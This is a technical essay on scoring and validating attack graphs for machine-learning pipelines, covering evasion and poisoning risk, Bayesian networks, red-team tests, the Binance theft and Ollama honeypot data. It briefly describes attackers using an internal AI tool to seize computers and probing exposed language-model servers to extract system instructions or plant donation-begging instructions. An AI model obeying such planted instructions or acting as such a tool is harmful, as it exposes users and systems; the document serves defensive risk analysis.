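Bitton and colleagues rate the performance of the label-only evasion attack as medium, which gives a likelihood of 0.61. The attack causes only tampering, one of three kinds of damage that they weight at a third each, so its impact is 0.33. Its risk is therefore 0.61 × 0.33 = 0.20.

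The poisoning path uses three weaknesses. The Apache bug is easy to exploit (0.71), the SQL injection is of medium difficulty (0.61), and the poisoning attack has low performance (0.35). Multiplied together, these scores give a likelihood of 0.152. Bitton and colleagues count both tampering and denial of service toward the path's impact, which totals 0.66, so the risk is 0.10. They conclude that the company should deal with evasion first. Poisoning would do more damage, but it requires two software bugs.

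Both paths lead to the same goal node, which therefore has a likelihood and a risk of its own. If the paths are independent, the likelihood is

$$1 - (1 - 0.61)(1 - 0.152) = 0.67.$$

The goal has an impact of 0.33, which gives it a risk of 0.22. Patching Apache would remove the poisoning path and lower the risk to 0.20. Stopping the evasion attack instead would lower it to 0.05. Scoring the goal with and without each defence is more useful than scoring the paths separately, because it measures how much each defence would reduce the risk.

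### How the ranking could change

The paper's printed equation for model weaknesses assigns 0.71 to low attack performance and 0.35 to high, but the worked example does the opposite. The printed equation looks like a copy of the one for software bugs, where high complexity makes an attack less likely, and it still has the label for traditional vulnerabilities. With 0.71 in place of 0.35, poisoning scores 0.203 and evasion 0.201, which reverses their ranking.

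The values in the example are surely the intended ones, since an attack that usually works should get a higher likelihood than one that usually fails. But a program that implements the equation as printed would lead the company to start with poisoning. Anyone adopting the formula should compare it with the 2023 journal version by Bitton and colleagues, and test their program on one attack that usually works and one that usually fails.

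The flip also depends on doubling the impact of poisoning, which is hard to justify. The formula assigns impact to a node, and both paths end at the same node, a wrong output for an input of the attacker's choice. In their review of techniques, Bitton and colleagues list the poisoning attack used here as tampering only, and reserve denial of service for poisoning that ruins a model's overall accuracy. If a poisoned model does wider damage, that damage should be a separate goal with its own score.

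Giving each kind of damage a weight of one third also conflicts with the expert survey. The experts gave tampering a weight of 0.066, denial of service 0.024 and information disclosure 0.081. When these weights are scaled to add up to 1, tampering gets 0.39 and denial of service 0.14. The table gives the path scores under each choice of weights.

| Impact of evasion and of poisoning | Evasion | Poisoning, as in the example (0.35) | Poisoning, as in the printed equation (0.71) |
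|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 and 0.66, as in the example | 0.201 | 0.100 | 0.203 |
| 0.33 for both | 0.201 | 0.050 | 0.101 |
| 0.39 and 0.53, from the experts' weights | 0.235 | 0.080 | 0.162 |

Evasion ranks first in five of the six comparisons and trails by 0.002 in the sixth. Ranking it first is therefore fairly safe for this system, given these inputs. Differences in the third decimal place are too small to act on.

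A program that applies the formula node by node can also count the same bug twice. The poisoning step requires write access to both the training records and their labels. In the example, access to the records gives access to the labels, so both privileges have the same likelihood, 0.71 × 0.61 = 0.433. The rule for attack steps multiplies them, which counts each of the two bugs twice and lowers the path's likelihood from 0.152 to 0.066. The step also requires the model to be vulnerable to both poisoning and transferred inputs. If each of these weaknesses gets 0.35, the likelihood drops further to 0.023. Bitton and colleagues did the calculation by hand and counted each weakness once.

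### Steps that succeed together

Multiplying the steps' probabilities is correct only if success at one step doesn't change the odds at the next. Counting a bug twice is an extreme case of breaking this condition. Zhang, Ou and colleagues, in *An empirical study of a vulnerability metric aggregation method*, tested a similar calculation on seven Windows servers at Kansas State University. They scanned the machines, generated MulVAL graphs and computed the likelihood that an attacker could take over each server.

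A server with 67 vulnerabilities in four applications scored 0.99, and one with four vulnerabilities in two applications scored 0.89. The gap seemed far too small. The department's administrator explained that the number of vulnerable applications matters more than the number of vulnerabilities. An attacker who doesn't understand an application will probably fail to exploit any of its vulnerabilities, even if it has ten, but ten applications with one vulnerability each give the attacker ten chances to find an application they understand.

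The smaller server's score is easy to reproduce. An attacker can exploit each bug with likelihood 0.6, but a user must first open something malicious, and Zhang and colleagues set the likelihood of that at 0.8. If an application has two bugs, the chance that at least one can be exploited is 1 − 0.4² = 0.84, so the attacker compromises the application with likelihood 0.8 × 0.84 = 0.672. With two such applications, the server's score is 1 − (1 − 0.672)² = 0.89.

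Zhang and colleagues then grouped the bugs in each application into a single node and gave it the value of the one easiest to exploit. Each application is now compromised with likelihood 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and the server's score drops to 1 − 0.52² = 0.73. The score of the server with 67 bugs drops only from 0.99 to 0.98, so the gap between the two servers widens to roughly what the administrator expected.

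Even the corrected scores were too high. Most of the bugs needed a user to open a file or web page, which people rarely do on a server, yet the model used a guessed probability of 0.8 throughout. With 0.1 instead, the smaller server would score 0.12, a bigger change than the correction for dependence made.

Treating linked steps as independent makes long attack paths look too unlikely. Suppose an attacker has to exploit the same flaw on two machines in a row, and each attempt on its own has a 60% chance of success. Multiplying gives 0.36. But an attacker who has broken into the first machine already has a working exploit for the second, so the second break-in is almost certain and the true probability is close to 0.6. When an attacker can choose among several similar attacks, the same assumption makes success look too likely.

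The example's poisoning path is a chain, so its score of 0.10 is probably too low. An attacker who can exploit an SQL injection can probably exploit a known Apache bug too. If everyone who manages the injection also manages the Apache bug, the two steps have a combined likelihood of 0.61 instead of 0.433, and the path's risk rises to 0.14. The path's likelihood can't exceed that of its hardest step, 0.35. With the doubled impact, that limit gives a risk of 0.23, which would put poisoning ahead of evasion. The goal's likelihood is less sensitive, staying between 0.61 and 0.76 however the two paths are related.

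### Models that share a base

Models adapted from the same downloaded model may share weaknesses, just as two machines with the same software do. Suppose an email attachment has to get past two malware filters built on one base model, and a crafted file fools each filter with likelihood 0.61. If the filters failed independently, the file would get past both with likelihood 0.61 × 0.61, or 0.37. But if 90% of the files that fool one filter also fool the other, the likelihood is 0.55, and the second filter adds very little protection.

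*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) found that, for both evasion and poisoning, whether an attack transfers from one model to another depends mainly on the target's inherent vulnerability and the complexity of the attacker's stand-in model. An attacker who downloads the base model the company started from should have an unusually good stand-in, although further training may have changed the company's version a lot. The company can measure transfer by crafting inputs against one of its models and trying them on the others.

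An analyst can put the measured rate into the graph by making transfer an attack step. This rule is an illustration and does not come from the published extension:

```
evasionAttack(Attacker, Pipeline2, Model2, tampering) :-
    evasionAttack(Attacker, Pipeline1, Model1, tampering),
    sameBase(Model1, Model2),
    queryAccess(Attacker, Pipeline2, Model2, decision, limited).
```

In the example above, the step gets a likelihood of 0.9. But the rule also works in the opposite direction, from the second model to the first, so the graph now contains a cycle. MulVAL can derive privileges through a cycle, but the scoring procedure of Bitton and colleagues can't score one. It scores a node only after everything that points to it, and each of these two nodes depends on the other's score. Zhang and colleagues name cycles and shared causes as the main difficulties in such calculations, and their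 method handles both.

A backdoor in the base model creates an even closer link, since one publisher's action affects every model built on that base. The analyst should represent the base model by a single fact that all the adapted models depend on, and count that fact only once in the calculation.

Weaknesses can also reinforce each other inside one prediction service. Image classifiers usually shrink a picture before the model processes it, and an attacker can hide a second picture that appears only after shrinking. Engineers have defended the shrinking step and the model separately, assuming each time that the other was sound. Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2022), in *The Interplay Between Vulnerabilities in Machine Learning Systems*, attacked both at once. Their method got past four of five defences for the shrinking step. It also needed smaller changes to the picture for the same number of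 queries, and this advantage held on Tencent's commercial image service. An analyst who tests the model alone and enters that success rate as the likelihood will underestimate the risk, so the test should cover the whole service.

### What a likelihood of 0.61 measures

Multiplying the numbers correctly doesn't help if they are not probabilities. The values 0.35, 0.61 and 0.71 are weights in the CVSS severity formula, not measured rates of attack success. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), the version 4.0 specification, describes CVSS as a way to communicate the characteristics and severity of vulnerabilities. The base score leaves out changes over time and the software's environment, both of which affect the chance of an attack.

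Analysts use CVSS anyway, because a score exists for nearly every known bug. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) scores attacks on language-model applications with CVSS version 3.1. For each attack step, such as "task injection", it selects one or more published CVEs that resemble the step and uses their ratings. The resulting scores are consistent, but they describe bugs in products other than the one being assessed. Version 3.1 also grades attack complexity only as low or high, so a bug with no version 2 rating cannot match the "medium" entry in Bitton and colleagues' table.

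In *Host Attack Graph for Botnet Propagation*, Neagu, Sterian and Irofti (2026) divide a bug's CVSS score by 10 and use the result as the probability that an exploit works, so an exploit for a bug with a score of 10 always works. They admit that this is "not ideal", since severity and probability are not linearly related, but consider it sufficient for comparing how botnets spread through simulated networks. A company deciding which server to patch needs a better estimate of that probability.

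An attack success rate is at least measured, but like the rates behind ATAG's path scores, it may not carry over to another system. It also depends on how many times the attacker can try. If attempts are independent, an attack that works 5% of the time has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. Repeating the attack doesn't help if it fails every time for the same reason.

None of these numbers measures how likely anyone is to attempt an attack. Zhang and colleagues explicitly assume that the attacker knows the whole network and attempts every route, so their result is the chance that a determined attacker succeeds. For attacks on models, there is little evidence to replace that assumption with. *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, a survey of 139 practitioners, notes that little is known about how often such attacks happen outside the laboratory.

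Better data exists for software bugs. FIRST also publishes the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a given CVE somewhere in the next 30 days. It updates the estimates daily from data on real attacks. In 2025 NIST proposed a companion metric, Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities (LEV), which uses a CVE's past EPSS scores to estimate the probability that attackers have already exploited it. For example, if a bug had an EPSS score of 2% in each of twelve successive 30-day periods, the probability that attackers exploited it during that time is 1 − 0.98¹², or about 22%.

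EPSS and LEV help analysts decide which bugs to address first, but their scores can't go directly into the risk formula. They estimate how likely it is that someone exploits a bug on any system, and a particular company's server may be a much less likely target, or a more likely one. They also cover only CVEs, so of the four weaknesses that the two paths exploit, only the Apache bug would have a score.

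### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network can represent dependence between attack steps, which simple multiplication of their probabilities ignores. It is a directed graph without cycles, and each node has a table that gives its probability for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it. To link two attack steps that share a cause, the analyst adds a node for that cause.

Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and succeed at each step with probability 0.9, while the others succeed with probability 0.3. The average is 0.6, as in the case of the two machines. For a chain of two steps, the network gives

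$$0.5 \times 0.9^2 + 0.5 \times 0.3^2 = 0.45,$$

where simple multiplication gives 0.36. For two alternative steps, of which one is enough, it gives 0.75 instead of 0.84.

Analysts can also update the network with new evidence. If an alarm confirms that an intruder controls the example's web server, the analyst sets that node to 1, and the likelihood of the poisoning path rises from 0.15 to 0.21. A successful step is also evidence of skill. In the example with skilled and unskilled attackers, somebody who has completed one step is skilled with probability 0.75, so their chance at the next step rises from 0.6 to 0.75. Analysts can also reason backwards from an outcome to its cause. If the model has given an attacker the wrong output, and the attacker would have tried both paths, the chance that they succeeded in poisoning the model is 0.152 / 0.67, or 23%.

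Conditional probability tables require the analyst to estimate more numbers. A full table for the poisoning rule, which has ten preconditions, would have 1,024 rows. In practice, the analyst uses a formula for AND and OR nodes and writes tables only where steps share a cause. The analyst also has to remove cycles from the graph before starting the calculation.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, compared several methods for estimating the harm from misuse of AI and chose Bayesian networks. They write that attack graphs can capture multi-step attacks but "become unwieldy at scale and often require strong independence assumptions". For simplicity, their own models also treat the number of attackers as independent of the chance of success, although easier attacks presumably attract more people.

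Two of their devices would improve the example's score, and one is a gate for exclusive choices. The figure of 0.67 applies if the attacker tries both paths, but an attacker with limited time might have to choose one. If 80% of attackers choose evasion and 20% poisoning, the likelihood is 0.8 × 0.61 + 0.2 × 0.152 = 0.52.

The other is a leak term, a small probability that the attacker succeeds in some way the model doesn't include. Murray and colleagues describe it but set it to zero to keep their models simple. It is worth keeping in an attack graph because it counteracts the closed-world assumption. With a leak of 0.1, which is a guess but a better one than zero, the example's likelihood rises only from 0.67 to 0.70. If the company blocked both paths, the graph would give a likelihood of 0.1 instead of 0.

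### Attackers, attempts and damage

A risk score of 0.20 has no unit. It can't be compared with the price of a firewall, and no later event could prove it wrong. Murray and colleagues instead estimate yearly damage as a product of four factors:

$$\text{yearly damage} = N \cdot n \cdot P \cdot D.$$

$N$ is the number of attackers, $n$ the number of attempts each makes in a year, $P$ the probability that an attempt succeeds and $D$ the damage from a success. An attack graph can help estimate only $P$. Estimates of the other three factors come from past incidents and from experts, who make their estimates separately, discuss them and then revise them. Each expert gives a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence in that range. A computer then draws values from these ranges many times to produce a spread of possible losses.

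To check that reviewers were paying attention, Murray and colleagues altered three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one cybersecurity expert, along with the reasons given for them. The expert objected to all three. This is reassuring, but it tested only one reviewer on one set of estimates. Murray and colleagues also warn that their method probably underestimates rare, very large losses.

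In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. In seven of them, the AI systems available in 2025 raised the estimated damage. Nine experts estimated one scenario in detail, and they disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the probabilities. Language models playing the part of experts came close to the human estimates for probabilities but differed more on the other factors. The factors that an attack graph leaves out are therefore the hardest to estimate. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers for now.

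A company can still use the four factors without knowing their values. In the example, an evasion attempt is about four times as likely to succeed as a poisoning attempt (0.61 against 0.152). Poisoning therefore causes more yearly damage only if its yearly attempts multiplied by its damage per success are more than about four times the same product for evasion. If attackers who can exploit one of the software bugs tend to be able to exploit the other, the threshold falls to about 2.9. The security team probably can't estimate how many people will try to poison the model next year, but it may well be able to judge whether poisoning would do four times as much damage. For instance, one altered training set might let through every fraudulent payment for an hour, while a crafted input gets only one payment past the model.

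## Testing the predictions against real attacks

Risk scores are useful only if the attack graph contains the routes that attackers would take. Sommestad and Sandström (2015) tested this for MulVAL in *An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool*. They had two teams attack a network for two days, then compared the machines the teams compromised with those MulVAL had marked as reachable. As far as they knew, this was the first such test of any attack graph tool. Zhang and colleagues' study of university servers had compared scores with an administrator's judgement rather than with the results of an attack.

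### Two days of attacks on 199 machines

The test took place in a cyber range, a closed network of virtual machines for security exercises. The targets were 199 machines in eight invented organisations, some with a handful of computers and others with several internal networks behind firewalls. The machines ran ordinary office and server software, much of it long out of date. Scripts simulated the employees by replaying a week of real browsing, e-mail and file use, recorded from 17 people in three organisations. Each script also clicked every link and opened every attachment it received.

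One team came from the Swedish Defence Research Agency and the other from the Swedish armed forces. For 48 hours in November 2012, they searched the eight networks for hidden secret keys, using only public tools and exploits. They logged 134 break-in attempts and took full control of 40 machines.

Sommestad and Sandström gave MulVAL unusually good information. They took the network layout from the files used to create the networks, the firewall facts from the firewalls' own settings, and the list of software bugs from a commercial scanner, Nexpose. MulVAL lets the analyst label users as open to social engineering, and they gave the scripted users that label. MulVAL then worked out on which machines an attacker from the internet could run code with full administrator rights. The graphs contained 495,360 attack paths.

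| MulVAL's prediction | Attackers took full control | Attackers did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible | 6 | 74 | 80 |
| Impossible | 34 | 85 | 119 |
| Total | 40 | 159 | 199 |

The attackers compromised 8% of the machines that MulVAL had marked as possible to compromise and 29% of those it had marked as impossible. The 80 machines it had marked as possible included six of the 40 that were compromised, but a random selection of 80 would have included about 16.

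### Why MulVAL missed 34 machines

On each of the 34 machines, the attackers used a bug that Nexpose had not reported. They compromised 24 machines through one of these, a Windows bug from 2008. Sommestad and Sandström then added the missing bugs by hand and ran MulVAL again, which corrected only seven of the 34 predictions.

The other 27 errors came from MulVAL's rules about what an exploit gives the attacker. Under those rules, a remote exploit gives the rights of some ordinary user, and only a local exploit gives full control. The bugs in question give full control immediately. When Sommestad and Sandström corrected this too, MulVAL predicted all 40 break-ins according to their results section, or all but one according to their conclusion. MulVAL's inference was sound, but its input data was incomplete and its rules about exploits were a poor fit for these bugs.

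An analyst of an ML pipeline can make the same mistake. The remote-exploit rule in the worked example gives the attacker the rights of the account that runs the service, which is "apache" on the web server. If the bug gives administrator rights instead, the attacker can also read files that "apache" cannot, such as a stored database password, and the graph leaves out every attack step that depends on that access.

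A test has to count false alarms as well as misses. If an attacker running code with any rights at all counts as a break-in, MulVAL predicts all 40 break-ins, but it also marks the vast majority of the machines that survived. That graph would not help an administrator choose what to patch.

The 74 false alarms are weaker evidence against MulVAL than the 34 misses. A failed attack doesn't prove that a machine is safe, and the teams often scanned a machine, saw nothing worth trying and moved on. Where they did attack, they mostly guessed passwords, mailed malware or attacked web applications, and rarely tried a reliable exploit from one of MulVAL's paths. Some of the 74 machines might have been compromised on a third day. A defender of MulVAL could also say that a graph shows only what is possible, however unlikely, which would excuse all 74 false alarms but not the 34 misses.

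The numbers may not carry over to other networks. The 34 misses trace back to only seven bugs, so they are not independent errors, and a network with other bugs could have produced a much better or worse result. Some machines had gone a decade without updates, but Sommestad and Sandström argue convincingly that old, well-known bugs should have been easier for the scanner to find. The scripted users distort the results more, because few real offices have staff who open every attachment. Labelling all the scripted users as gullible probably added to the false alarms.

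The result overstates how well the predictions would hold for an ML pipeline, because the range had no custom-built applications. A pipeline consists largely of a company's own scripts and jobs, which a scanner of known bugs can't assess.

### Tests since 2015

No published test appears to compare an attack graph of an ML system with what attackers then did to it. Most later work on other systems does not involve real attackers either.

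The most encouraging result comes from Katsikeas, Rencelj Ling and colleagues (2024), who looked for evidence against their own tool, coreLang. It is a language for describing ordinary IT systems, and a program uses those descriptions to generate attack graphs and simulate attacks. On average, the simulations gave better assessments than human experts, although some experts did better on particular questions. Both did clearly better than random guesses. The project page, *coreLang validation*, lists data from penetration-testing training among the points of comparison. The simulations started from a model of each system, so the comparison probably doesn't capture the scanner errors that caused so many problems in the Swedish test.

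*The MAL Simulator* (2026), which simulates attacks and defences on graphs of the same family, does not test predictive accuracy. It explains that a fair comparison needs an attacker who follows the same strategy in the simulator and on the real test network, which is hard to build. The team did check a smaller assumption, that false alarms from intrusion detectors spread evenly over machines and attack steps, and found that they cluster on certain steps and on the machines of ordinary users.

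In this literature, "validated" can mean that simulated attacks were checked for consistency, rather than compared with real ones. In *A Quantitative Framework for the Validation of Twin-Based Cyber Defense*, Baiardi and Sammartino (2025) run thousands of simulated intrusions and check that, at each step, the attacker held the required privileges and gained the expected ones. This catches faulty logic, but a graph built on a scan that missed half the bugs would still pass.

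The closest thing to a test on an AI application concerns lists of threats instead of attack paths. In *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) used two practice applications with publicly known flaws to count how many a tool finds from the design documents alone. One is a mock bank with 63 flaws, 10 of them in its AI customer support. Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool, which relies on a threat library, covered 35 of the 63 but none of the 10 in the AI customer support. The team's own tool, which uses GPT-5, covered 58, including all 10, in its best configuration. These results for the newer tool may be too high because that configuration merged two sets of runs, the scoring did not penalise false alarms, and GPT-5 may have recognised the applications from its training data, though the team renamed them to reduce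 that risk.

Finding separate flaws is also easier than finding a chain. Four of the web-hacking challenges that Stevanovic and Wachter gave to MulVAL require two kinds of flaw, and the graphs contained both kinds for only one of the four.

### Expert estimates and observed exploits

A correct attack path still needs a likelihood, which experts often estimate. *Success Rate of Remote Code Execution Attacks* (Holm, Sommestad and colleagues, 2012) checked such estimates at Baltic Cyber Shield, an international exercise where 16 attackers attacked networks that six teams defended. Before the exercise, 15 participants estimated how often an attempt to run code remotely would succeed in eight scenarios. The scenarios varied the severity of the bug, whether the attacker was a legitimate user of the service, and whether the machine had a certain memory protection.

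The exercise could test only one of the eight scenarios. For that scenario, a formula fitted to the experts' answers gave a predicted success rate of 80%. In the exercise, 56 of 169 attempts succeeded, or 33%. The most accurate of the 15 experts had estimated 50%.

The spread between machines is more worrying than the average. Success rates ranged from 5.6% on the name servers (one attempt in 18) to 77.8% on the external firewalls (seven in nine), although the services on all seven kinds of machine had bugs that CVSS rates as high-severity. Bitton and colleagues' three likelihoods come from a different CVSS field, but nothing suggests that they match real success rates any better.

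Part of the gap may come from different meanings of "attack". The experts may have imagined an attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt has a 33% chance of success, four independent attempts have an 80% chance of at least one success, which matches the experts' figure. Over the whole exercise, the attackers got into every kind of machine at least once, so the success rate is 100% if a long campaign counts as one attack. The data are also rough, since the logs did not always record which service the attackers had exploited, and the team did not know for every machine whether the attackers counted as legitimate users.

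### The Binance theft, step by step

Analysts can also check the predictions against real incidents, although nobody drew a graph beforehand, by asking whether the rules and facts would have produced each step of a documented attack. On 29 October 2026, attackers stole about $6.34 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denies it. Binance published a preliminary report within days, and Help Net Security's *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* (2026) gives a full account of the theft. Binance does not run the kind of pipeline in the worked example, but one step of the attack went through an internal AI tool.

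| Step | What a graph would have needed |
|---|---|
| June: an engineer looking for an AI coding tool installs a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program that installs other software | A missing fact: engineers install software from outside |
| The attackers learn who works on the wallet systems | A new rule: knowledge of staff is not a privilege in MulVAL |
| September: a second engineer runs a malicious "assignment" from a fake job interview on a company computer | An existing kind of rule, if the analyst had labelled the engineer as open to social engineering |
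| 20 October: the attackers use that computer and an internal AI tool to take over two more engineers' computers | A new rule for what the tool can do to other machines |
| One of the two holds a token that permits deploying containers | A missing fact: where such tokens are stored |
| 29 October: stolen credentials open the other engineer's computer | An existing rule for stolen accounts |
| A new container reaches the service that signs wallet transactions | A missing fact: what a deployed container may contact |
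| The signing service gives the attackers rights over a wallet | A new rule: the service accepts requests from whoever reaches it |

The right-hand column is reconstructed from press accounts, and the investigation is still open, but few of the steps look like the vulnerable-service attacks that MulVAL's original rules describe. Most of what was missing concerns people, stored credentials and permissions, which bug scanners don't report.

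The reports do not explain how the AI tool gave the attackers control of other computers. If it could run code on colleagues' machines on request, one rule would cover the step. This one is an illustration:

```
execCode(Attacker, Target, User) :-
    execCode(Attacker, Host, _),
    takesTasksFrom(Agent, Host),
    runsCodeOn(Agent, Target, User).
```

The rule is easy to write after the event, but including the tool in the graph in the first place is harder. A team that assessed only the wallet systems would probably have left out an internal AI assistant.

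Binance noticed the June break-in, replaced the engineer's computer and reset the credentials, so the attackers lost every privilege that a standard graph would record. They still knew the engineer's role and the names of colleagues, and they targeted the same engineer again in October. According to The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026), Binance stopped 57 suspected North Korean attacks during 2026, many of which used fake interviews or malicious developer tools. Blocked attempts like these are an easy source of test data, because an analyst can check whether the graph has a starting position that matches each one. By June, those starting positions should have included an engineer's laptop.

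The Binance theft went on for nearly four hours after the first transfer, according to iTnews' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026). Suspending withdrawals did not stop all of it, and Binance had to build new procedures to revoke the attackers' authorisations. MulVAL can't represent this race between the attackers and Binance, because an attacker in a logical attack graph never loses a privilege.

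### Exposed AI servers

The attacks on Ray servers that JFrog describes need far less reconstruction, because the attackers only had to connect. MulVAL's remote-exploit rule covers the whole break-in if the input facts include the weakness. Ray's CVE is disputed, so an analyst who drops disputed entries gets a graph with no attack path. A safer approach is to add a rule that anyone who can connect to a service that runs jobs without a login can execute code on it. This rule needs no CVE and also covers the other platforms with the same default.

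*OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) provides direct evidence of what attackers try against language-model servers. The study used four decoys that imitated Ollama servers. Ollama is a popular program for running language models on one's own machines, and it requires no login by default. A search engine for connected devices listed nearly 20,000 Ollama servers open to the internet. The decoys, two in a commercial cloud and two at a university, ran for 84 days from 29 June 2026 and returned prepared answers instead of running a model. They received 290,887 requests from 2,793 addresses.

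| What the visitor asked for | Requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The server's version or its list of models | 230,841 | 79.4% |
| An answer to a prompt or other input | 56,063 | 19.3% |
| Downloading, creating, uploading or deleting a model | 3,983 | 1.4% |

Much of this was harmless or at least ambiguous. Research scanners visit every public server, and most prompts were sums or requests to repeat a word, probably to find out whether a real model was answering. The serious attempts were in the smallest group:

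- 55 download requests gave a file path instead of a model's name, pointing at cloud credentials, private login keys or the password file.
- Some requests to create a model carried commands for installing software that mines cryptocurrency.
- 29 requests tried to create a model under the name of a well-known one, and others planted instructions that would make the model ask its users for a Bitcoin donation.

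Outside that group, some visitors used prompts to look for system instructions, passwords or other people's conversations, and a few offered the model tools for reading and writing files.

MulVAL's standard rules cover the mining attempts once the facts include the right bug. They handle the file paths badly, because the original rule set left out bugs that only leak data, and here the leaked data would let the attacker into the next machine. The registry rules written for the worked example come closest to covering the copied model names, but they would have to drop the requirement for a stolen account, since anybody who can reach the port of an Ollama server with default settings can write to its model store.

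These attacks differ from those at the top of the expert ranking behind CMLVSS, which puts copying a model through queries and evasion using only its labels first. The decoys were unlikely to attract either, because they advertised public models and made no decisions worth evading. Their design also prevented them from recording attacks on training data or movement between machines. The experts ranked severity, not frequency, so the ranking may still be right for a company with a valuable private model. But a team that sets its priorities by the ranking alone could spend months on query limits while its model server exposes credentials to outsiders.

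Decoys can also help estimate the number of attackers and the number of attempts each makes, two factors in the yearly-damage formula. Over the 84 days, 45 addresses tried to download a model onto a decoy. If new ones kept appearing at that rate, there would be about 200 a year. But each address may not be a separate attacker. Nearly two-thirds of all addresses touched only one of the four decoys, which could mean many small attackers or a few with large pools of addresses. Attempts per attacker are just as hard to estimate. The median visitor sent a decoy two or three requests, and one sent 63,690, so an average would be misleading.

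### A test that an organisation can run

Decoys count attempts but can't show whether an attack on the real system would succeed. For that, an organisation can repeat the Swedish test on a small scale:

1. Save the facts, rules and scores with a date. For each machine, data set and model in scope, write down which privileges an attacker can gain, by which path, in how much time and with how many attempts.
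2. Commission a red team that has not seen the graph. Give it the starting position that the graph assumes, and let it attack everything in scope, including whatever the graph marks as safe.
3. Have the team log every attempt, with the failures, and record some of its screens to check the logs.
4. Count the misses and the false alarms, and list separately the predicted paths that nobody tried.
5. Trace each error to a fact, a rule or a score.

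The red team must not see the graph at first, because a team that follows it will test only the predicted paths. It might find false alarms but would never find a miss, and the 34 misses were the most important result in 2012. After this blind phase, the team can use the graph to test the predicted paths it hasn't tried. That settles many of the cases that Sommestad and Sandström had to leave open.

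The red team should poison a copy of the training data, and the test has to last until a model trained on that copy goes live. The team's starting position also matters more than in an ordinary test. The Binance attackers spent months deceiving their targets, and no company will pay a red team to do that. Instead, a company can give the team an engineer's laptop on the first day and assume the deception would have succeeded.

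The worked example below illustrates the tracing. Its predictions come from the graph, but its results are invented and assume a team that works for two days with one customer account.

| Privilege | Prediction | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run code on the web server | Possible | Gained | Correct |
| Change the training records | Possible, by SQL injection | Gained, with a password found on the web server | Correct, but by another path |
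| Run code on the feature store | Impossible | Gained with the same password | Miss |
| Write to the model registry | Impossible | Not gained | Correct |
| Get a wrong output through queries | Possible | Not gained | Apparent false alarm |

The analyst corrects one thing at a time and runs MulVAL again after each change. Adding the stored password as a fact produces the second path to the training records. If the graph still has no path to running code on the feature store, the rules also need one that lets a database administrator start programs on the machine. In the Swedish test, an analyst who stopped after correcting the scan would have blamed Nexpose for everything and left 27 of the 34 errors in place.

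A table of compromised machines would count the predicted change to the training records as correct, yet the company would have fixed the SQL injection and wrongly believed it was safe. Even with a corrected scan, none of the paths that MulVAL gave for the compromised machines exactly matched the real attack. An evaluation should therefore check the predicted paths as well as the predicted privileges.

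The failed evasion attack probably does not mean the prediction was wrong. If fooling the model takes about 5,000 queries and one account can send 1,000 a day, as in the earlier illustration, a two-day test allows only 2,000. Testing a prediction about an attacker who has a month requires either a longer test or a higher query limit for the red team.

Testing scores takes much more data than testing paths. If the graph gives evasion a likelihood of 0.61 and the team succeeds in 12 of 20 attempts, the true rate could plausibly lie between 0.36 and 0.81, a range that includes two of the three values in Bitton and colleagues' scheme. Narrowing the range to five percentage points either side would take about 370 attempts, which is feasible for an attack that a script can repeat but not for a break-in by hand.

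Automated attackers make attacks easier to repeat. *Incalmo* (2025), a system in which language models attack networks of several machines, had five trials of up to 75 minutes on each test network, and its evaluation measures the share of critical assets it reached in at least one trial. Pooling the trials this way helps find routes that an attack graph missed, because one success is enough to show that a route exists. Estimating how likely an attack is to succeed requires keeping the five results separate.

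After the corrections, the graph will match the red team's results because the analyst adjusted it to fit them. The next test should therefore cover a part of the system that the first team never touched. The analyst should freeze the corrected rules before that test and count misses and false alarms from zero.
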